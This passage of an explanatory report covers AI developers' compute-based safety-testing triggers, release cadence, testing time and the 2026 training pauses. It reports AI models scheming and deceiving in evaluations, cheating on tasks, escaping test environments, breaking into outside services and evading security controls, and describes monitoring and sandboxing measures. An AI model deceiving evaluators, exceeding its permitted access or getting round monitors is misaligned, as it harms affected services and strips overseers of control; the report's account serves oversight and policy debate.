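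A map from loss to abilities would also go out of date. Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same loss keep getting more capable each year, as post-training improves. An ability that first appears at a loss of 0.70 may therefore also appear in a later model with a loss of 0.72. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. From this, forecasters can tell roughly how much change to expect, but little about what kind.

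Smaller steps help because they produce more intermediate models, which can show partial progress. If OpenAI had trained a GPT-3 model with 50 billion parameters, researchers would probably have seen it get some of the digits right in five-digit sums. But a developer benefits only if it has already thought to test the ability and has broken it into steps it can score. AISI, for example, had built its 32-step network before Mythos arrived. If nobody has thought to test for a dangerous ability, even a dozen intermediate models would give no warning of it.

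## The step sizes that developers promised to test

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would repeat their safety tests each time effective compute grew by 4x, 2x and 6x respectively. Under such a rule, a company tests intermediate models even when it goes straight from one flagship to a much larger one. These multiples are the best public evidence of how much each company thought a model could change before its last test results became outdated. All three companies have since removed the multiples from their policies.

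### What OpenAI meant by gradual

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, less than three weeks before it released GPT-4. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was its term for AI systems generally smarter than people. The company argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because it would give the public and governments time to adapt. It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. It also thought the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute, but gave no rate or date.

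Many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon, while chips were still fairly scarce, because the shortage would keep any developer from suddenly scaling up enormously. This is an argument for gradual progress made in small, quick steps, so closely spaced releases would be consistent with it.

In a commentary reproduced on the wiki page *GPT-4*, the blogger Scott Alexander admired the statement but compared it to an oil company's fine words about climate change. He pointed out that OpenAI was promising to behave well at some indefinite later point, once it had decided AI was a threat, and was not planning to stop any of its ordinary business.

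### The three triggers

Anthropic gave a number seven months later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three companies belong to, explains the general form of such policies in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and sets out how and when it will test for them and how the results will affect training and release.

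| Policy | Original trigger for new tests | What later versions did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, September 2023 | "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months | October 2024: kept 4x, lengthened three months to six. February 2026: replaced both with regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | April 2025: tied tests to new releases and major internal systems |
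| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, May 2024 | "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" | February 2025: regular tests, with no multiple |

The commitments differed in strength. Anthropic wrote that it would run the tests, while Google DeepMind wrote only that it was aiming to.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed how the company applied the multiple. Anthropic would first run quick checks, then a full assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it had either a 4x gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training and ways of using the model. Anthropic said the old three-month deadline had led its teams to test more often but less well.

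Comparing each model with the last one *fully assessed* is a good design. Three successive releases that each gain 1.6x would look minor next to their immediate predecessors, but their combined gain of 4.1x would set off the trigger.

If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 2x gain takes about three months, a 4x gain six and a 6x gain eight. Anthropic's two conditions would therefore be met at about the same time. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated in October 2026, a 4x gain takes about three months.

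### How many tests fall inside one training run

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained before any of these policies existed, took about 67 times as much raw compute as GPT-3. That is slightly more than six doublings or three 4x steps (both 64x), so a company following either rule would have had to test several times before the run ended.

The table assumes a 95-day run at constant speed, with GPT-3 as the last model tested.

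| Trigger | Tests due when compute reaches | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times GPT-3's | 3, 6, 11, 23, 45 and 91 |
| 4x | 4, 16 and 64 times | 6, 23 and 91 |
| 6x | 6 and 36 times | 9 and 51 |

The tests would cluster at the start of the run. Under the 4x rule, two would fall in the first 23 days and none in the next 68, when the model would be surpassing anything its developer had seen. Under the 2x rule, the first three would come within nine days of one another. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, so OpenAI would have had to rely on quick automated tests or pause the run to wait for results.

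The triggers are defined in effective compute, which bunches the tests even more tightly at the start of a run. By the headline estimate of efficiency gains, GPT-4 had about 1,200 times GPT-3's effective compute, enough for ten doublings, five 4x steps or three 6x steps. GPT-4's training run would have matched GPT-3's effective compute within two hours, and the first 4x test would have been due before the end of the first day. That test would be nearly useless, because a very large network trained on very little text is much weaker than its compute implies. A sensible developer would skip the earliest tests and add some near the end.

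Anthropic had partly planned for the delay between reaching a trigger and finishing the tests. The first version of its policy aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning the tests should give a warning while the model was still at least a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous ability. If a model passed, its effective compute could grow 4x before the next test and still leave a 1.5x margin. At constant speed, training could then continue for another 50% of the time it had already run while staff finished testing.

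The buffer only works if a weaker model shows some measurable sign of the ability, which often depends on tests that give partial credit.

### Whether companies tested partway through

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Several of these cards describe tests of versions that came before the final one. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) lists six snapshots that went through its tests for dangerous abilities: an early one with little post-training, two that would help with any request, two release candidates and the released model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, from the same month, describes automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained versions.

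Early tests have also changed what a company did. In 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further before launch. Without that test, Anthropic might have learned of the problem much closer to release.

This is good evidence that companies test models partway through development, but weak evidence that they kept to the multiples they promised. The cards don't give each snapshot's effective compute, so outsiders can't check whether companies tested at every 2x or 4x increase. Most of the snapshots also seem to come from post-training, when nearly all of the pretraining compute had already been used.

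In August 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 was not far enough beyond Opus 4 to need a full assessment, because it met neither condition for one. The company ran many of the tests anyway, which its policy did not require, but Anthropic itself judged whether the conditions were met.

### What a trigger for tests leaves open

The triggers committed developers to run tests but did not limit how large a step they could take. Under the 4x rule, a company could multiply its effective compute a thousandfold in one training run if it ran five tests along the way. Any restraint had to come from the other half of each policy, which covered what the company would do if a test found something dangerous.

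A trigger based on compute can also miss gains from post-training. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, o1 used at most 1.3x the raw compute of GPT-4o, well below even OpenAI's 2x trigger. But o1 scored 13.9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 12 months of progress at the reasoning-model rate of 14 points a year, and more than two years at the slower rate before reasoning models.

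Counting effective compute helps with this, since researchers have estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a 10x increase in compute on two tests. But estimates of a new method's effective compute can depend on the assumptions. For example, the two estimates for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 are 1.8x, well under Anthropic's trigger, and 4.2x, just over it.

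Each company had a second condition that could catch such cases. OpenAI's "major algorithmic breakthrough" clearly covers reasoning models, though the company has to recognise the breakthrough first. The calendar rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were cruder, but they were the easiest part of the policies to check because they needed almost no judgement.

### From fixed multiples to risk reports

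Google DeepMind was the first to drop its multiple. The February 2025 version of its framework kept the idea of a safety buffer and allowed for more frequent tests if progress sped up. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2x rule with a list of cases in which it would test, including any frontier model it planned to release and any AI agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially advanced what its systems could do. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

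Anthropic kept the 4x step the longest. Its first policy also went further than other developers' by promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, recommends measures for the whole industry and sets out a roadmap of safety goals and a system of published risk reports that outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

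There is a reasonable case for dropping the multiples. They suited a period when most of a model's ability came from one long pretraining run, which was no longer true by 2025. Regular reports can also cover models that a company uses internally but never releases. But outsiders could at least ask whether a company had tested at 4x, and it is much harder to show that a company has failed to test "regularly". The argument about competitors is weaker as a reason for dropping a test trigger, since extra tests are a far smaller burden than a pause.

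The stated commitments were a poor guide to what developers did in late 2026. OpenAI interrupted the training of its strongest models and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, and neither company was following a numerical rule when it did so.

### Pachocki's common limits

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expected the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as past ones. Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and proposed turning the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy into mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforceable by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

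In November Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a first limit, measured by pretraining loss and other metrics, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The example milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Further limits would follow. Unlike the test triggers, these limits would cap the size of a step.

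Pachocki picked a pretraining measure because of monitoring, even though post-training produced most of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025. A reasoning model gets much of its ability from text that its developer can read. Better pretraining makes the model smarter without any written reasoning, which leaves the developer less to monitor. A limit on loss would therefore restrict the kind of progress that is hardest to monitor. It would not address as directly the two other reasons Pachocki gives for why monitoring is getting worse, which are that models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

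Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, in an essay that Constantin summarises. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it, so developers can agree with the proposal without changing their plans.

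### Objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan, who has overseen Anthropic's scaling policy since 2024, agreed with the aim but objected to using loss as the main measure. Loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, so developers could keep improving their models without crossing the limit. Judging by Ivanov's open-weight models, a strict limit might slow progress by about half, and by less if developers moved staff and chips into post-training.

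Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the limit by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. For example, a company that had to stay above 0.70 on a test of its own code could train its model on less code, so that the model scored worse on the test but kept improving at everything else. This matters little while loss is a research tool, because a company that distorts its figures misleads only itself, but the company has a strong reason to distort them once they decide whether it may continue.

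Kaplan also argues that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's own September essay offers some support for this. It describes how a model with generally good values can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend its reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. If so, a developer that responded to a loss limit with much more reinforcement learning could end up with a model whose reasoning is easier to read but whose aims are worse.

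The disagreement depends on which of these dangers is greater, and the published evidence doesn't show which is. A limit that also covered reinforcement learning would avoid the trade-off, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include one. Kaplan would combine measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

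Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises a practical problem with a shared limit on loss. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If Anthropic used 20% more tokens for the same text, a model with a loss of 0.84 under OpenAI's tokenizer would have a loss of 0.70 under Anthropic's. A common limit of 0.70 would then stop Anthropic at a capability level well below the one at which it stopped OpenAI. Developers could largely solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of private texts held by someone outside the companies.

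Other commentators were more favourable. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. A METR colleague, Tenobrus, considered it much better than compute, since so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's gains in 2026. Better pretraining methods lower the loss however much compute they use, so a limit on perplexity would capture them.

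### Amodei's principles for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to regulate the pace of development as a whole. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he expects an extra year or two of studying them to be very useful.

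If this argument is right, it weakens the case for taking small steps from the beginning, because many of the intermediate models that the 2023 triggers would have produced were not worth much study. But it also means that intermediate models are more valuable now, just as the companies have stopped promising to test at fixed intervals.

In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation:

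- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight
- pacing of the frontier

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

As a speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Either rule would be easier to check than a multiple of effective compute, because an embedded evaluator needs only two dates. Either rule would slow the feedback from one model to the next without limiting how much stronger the next model could be.

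## Time between models, time for testing, and pauses

The effect of a 14-day or 90-day wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship about every two months.

### Release dates

The table leaves out minor versions and small models. The last column is mostly empty because developers seldom disclose when they finish training.

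| Model | Released | Months since the developer's previous flagship | Known wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | – | Largest version held back nine months |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 16 | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 21 | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 12 | Seven months after training |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 | |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 7 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 2.8 | |
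| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1.6 | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.7 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 3.2 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 1.0 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 2.8 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1.6 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 2.5 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | After 18 August 2026 | At least 1.3 | Slowed over hacking ability |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | – | |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude | 14 March 2023 | – | About a year after training |
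| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 3.9 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 7.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 3.6 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 8.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 2.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 3.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 2.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 1.4 | |
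| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.4 | Nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model of the same class |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 1.5 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | About 2 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | About 2 | |

OpenAI's average gap between models was 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 2.2 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's average gap was about five months up to Opus 4 and about two months after it. The gaps between OpenAI's whole-number generations also shrank, from 33 months to 29 and then to a little over a year.

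A short gap between releases doesn't prove that testing was short, because a company can develop several models at once. But it limits what a company can learn from one model in time for the next. The largest training runs take an estimated three to four months. With flagships two months apart, a developer that pretrains each one from scratch has to start the next before releasing the current one. What users discover in the first weeks can still influence the next model's post-training but comes too late for its pretraining. The problem is smaller if, as Vladimir Nesov suspects, developers build several releases on the same pretrained model.

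### The early waits: GPT-2, Claude and GPT-4

A company can delay releasing a model or delay training the next one. Delaying release protects the public and gives staff time to study the model, but the company can still use it internally and train a stronger one in the meantime. The best-known early cases were all delayed releases.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers who studied misuse, bias and how easily people could spot the model's writing. In one of these studies, readers rated the full model's text only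 slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, at 6.91 compared with 6.72 out of 10.

The staged release of GPT-2 was close to what advocates of small steps want, a series of increasingly strong models with time to study each. But holding back a model only works while nobody else can build it. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the largest GPT-2 that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

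Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it released Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude came out on the same day as GPT-4. Anthropic delayed the release to avoid setting off a race, and more time for testing was a by-product.

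OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In those seven months it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and had more than 50 outside experts look for ways to misuse it. METR's predecessor, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. The actual delay was slightly shorter, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running a version of GPT-4 since early February. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

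### The lull after GPT-4 and the call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. OpenAI had written a month earlier that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. The letter quoted this passage and said that this point had come.

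No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that its Gemini model was still in training. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 2.4 times as much compute as training GPT-4, so at least one company probably did what the letter asked developers not to do. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

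Yet training compute did level off after GPT-4. The letter could have caused this only if developers had quietly complied, and there is little sign they did.

Hardware is a better explanation for the first part. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute needs about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, over 100 days, the number of H100 chips required is:

(2.1 × 10^26) ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 61,000

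In May 2023, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping the H100 in volume, and Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be glad if people used its products less. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in the second half of 2024. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, the first models known to have used about ten times GPT-4's compute or more, both came out in February 2025.

By then the methods had changed, since OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024. The change explains why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, but not why nobody trained a much larger model in 2023. The lull seems to have come first from a chip shortage and then from a better use for the chips. Caution may have played some part, but the lull can be explained without it.

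### How much time testers had

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for dangerous abilities in GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test OpenAI's newest models. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its testing for catastrophic risks.

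OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A program can run thousands of test questions overnight, and the company tests earlier snapshots of a model during training. But automated tests find only problems that somebody has thought to look for, and nobody had presumably thought to look for the ones that took two months to appear in GPT-4. A week is also short for outside evaluators, since a METR time horizon estimate alone usually takes at least one or two weeks.

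METR had about three weeks with o3 and described its evaluation as done in a relatively short time, with simple tools. The evaluation probably underestimated what the model could do. With GPT-5, METR had roughly four weeks and better information. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes a checklist of assurances that OpenAI filled in, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

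The extra information probably helped more than the extra week. An evaluator that can read a model's reasoning and ask how the company trained it can learn more in four weeks than one that sees only the answers could in several months. METR warned that extending the approach as models improved would take considerable work.

Several arrangements in 2026 gave outsiders more time with models. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), an executive order in June created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the US government confidential access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Anthropic began working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. These evaluators work inside the company between releases, so their time with a model need not depend on its launch date.

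### Whether developers time releases against rivals

Labs seem to have timed some releases to compete with each other. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-5. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day.

But with this many releases, some will fall close together by chance. Anthropic launched seven flagships between August 2025 and July 2026, and a little over a quarter of the days in that year were within a week of one of those launches. OpenAI released six flagships and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same period. If the timing were unrelated, about two of those seven releases would fall within a week of an Anthropic launch. Three did (GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5), so the dates alone are weak evidence that the two companies time releases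 against each other.

Accounts from inside the companies are stronger evidence. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, only a month after GPT-5.1. The *Washington Post* also reported that GPT-4o's launch date determined how long the model was tested, when the testing should have determined the launch date.

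It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a company has delayed a model. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, saying it needed more safety tests. Gizmodo reported speculation that the real reason was the unexpectedly strong performance of Kimi K2, a free Chinese model, though nothing confirmed this. OpenAI released its model within a month.

The median leader on Epoch AI's index keeps first place for about seven weeks, so a company that holds back a finished model for that long could lose a typical lead.

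### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, giving them a chance to fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a similar model, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Like the staged release of GPT-2, the delay gave people outside the company time to prepare, but the stakes were much higher and no rival had made a replica freely available.

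OpenAI similarly slowed the release of Astra in August because it had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks.

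Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than the ones they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

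Anthropic has a good point, because the models that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so during training and testing, when no customer was using them. A company that keeps its best model private also loses the warnings that millions of users would provide, while its own staff may use the model to build the next one.

Release dates can misrepresent the pace of progress when the wait between finishing a model and releasing it changes. Suppose a developer finishes two models 20 months apart, but releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The release dates would be only 14 months apart, and progress would look over 40% faster than it was. This may explain some of the apparent speedup after GPT-4, because no later flagship is known to have waited as long as GPT-4 did.

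If waits before release get longer, as they seem to have done in late 2026, the error is in the opposite direction. The public record would then show slower progress even though the strongest models inside the companies kept improving.

### The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most were by Claude Mythos 5, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

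These incidents led to the first known pauses in training at leading developers, and the companies held up different things:

| Announced | Company | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Open-ended |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks and outside hacking tests on pre-release models | Several weeks for the training |
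| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it had more safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its time in August. OpenAI isolated the computers that run model-written code and restricted their internet access. It also extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely serious breach, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The company continued smaller training runs, partly to gather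 evidence about whether the large one would be safe.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. It stopped the kinds of reinforcement learning task it considered riskiest while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed environments where models run code. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Most training had resumed by September. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, which temporarily reduced independent testing, though a safety pause would ideally allow time for it.

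Safety problems clearly prompted these pauses, but both companies also had commercial reasons to look careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings and seemed to be competing over who took safety more seriously. Semafor argued that OpenAI had to fix its agents because a company with unreliable products won't last. If so, a commercial motive can produce a real pause, at least when customers would notice the danger. It gives much less protection against a model that behaves well for customers and badly only when nobody is checking.

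More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki were among them. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they work for the companies that would have to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable ones that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

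About five weeks after describing its new safeguards, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, which shows that a single pause may not be enough. Lotz reports that an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. If that happened after the August changes, those changes were insufficient or did not yet cover that model. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, in one of the clearest cases of test results changing a release date. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

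### Anthropic's delay to January 2027

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January.

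Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improved, which had delayed some launches. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders in that area. Dozens had moved earlier. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

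Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says this research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The earlier rough calculation from METR's findings suggested that Anthropic's methods were improving about 45-fold a year. At that rate, six weeks of uninterrupted research would make the January run about 1.5 times as efficient as the one planned for November. Moving staff to safety work should lower that figure, but the first model after the delay could still be a slightly larger step than it would have been without the delay. Anthropic also did not say that it was stopping the post-training of existing models, which has produced much of the recent progress.

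Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's newly listed shares closed nearly 16% higher that day, though the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the delay matters much less than Amodei suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model a six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It expects the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research to do more:

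| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the group's assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. The ranking of the two measures is more believable than the exact figures. A wait before research use applies to every new model that advances the frontier, while postponing a training run happens only once.

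Anthropic's flagships have come out about two months apart since May 2025, so the 14-day wait is about a quarter of the usual gap. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be about as long as the gap or longer. Unless releases slowed, a successor would often be ready before Anthropic's researchers could use the previous model to improve anything. That would seriously change how the company works, which may be why Amodei proposes the longer wait as a law for everyone and describes Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

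Lifland's group would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had said in August that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company. Amodei still rejects a full stop.

Other critics focus on Anthropic's position in the race. Dave Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. But a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself gives rivals a chance to catch up, so this suspicion fits Amodei's proposed law better than the January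 decision.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic can push other developers towards safer practices more effectively if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence while it tries to raise safety standards, and that the standards it is setting are still badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others from second place. If that is right, Anthropic could wait considerably longer than six weeks.
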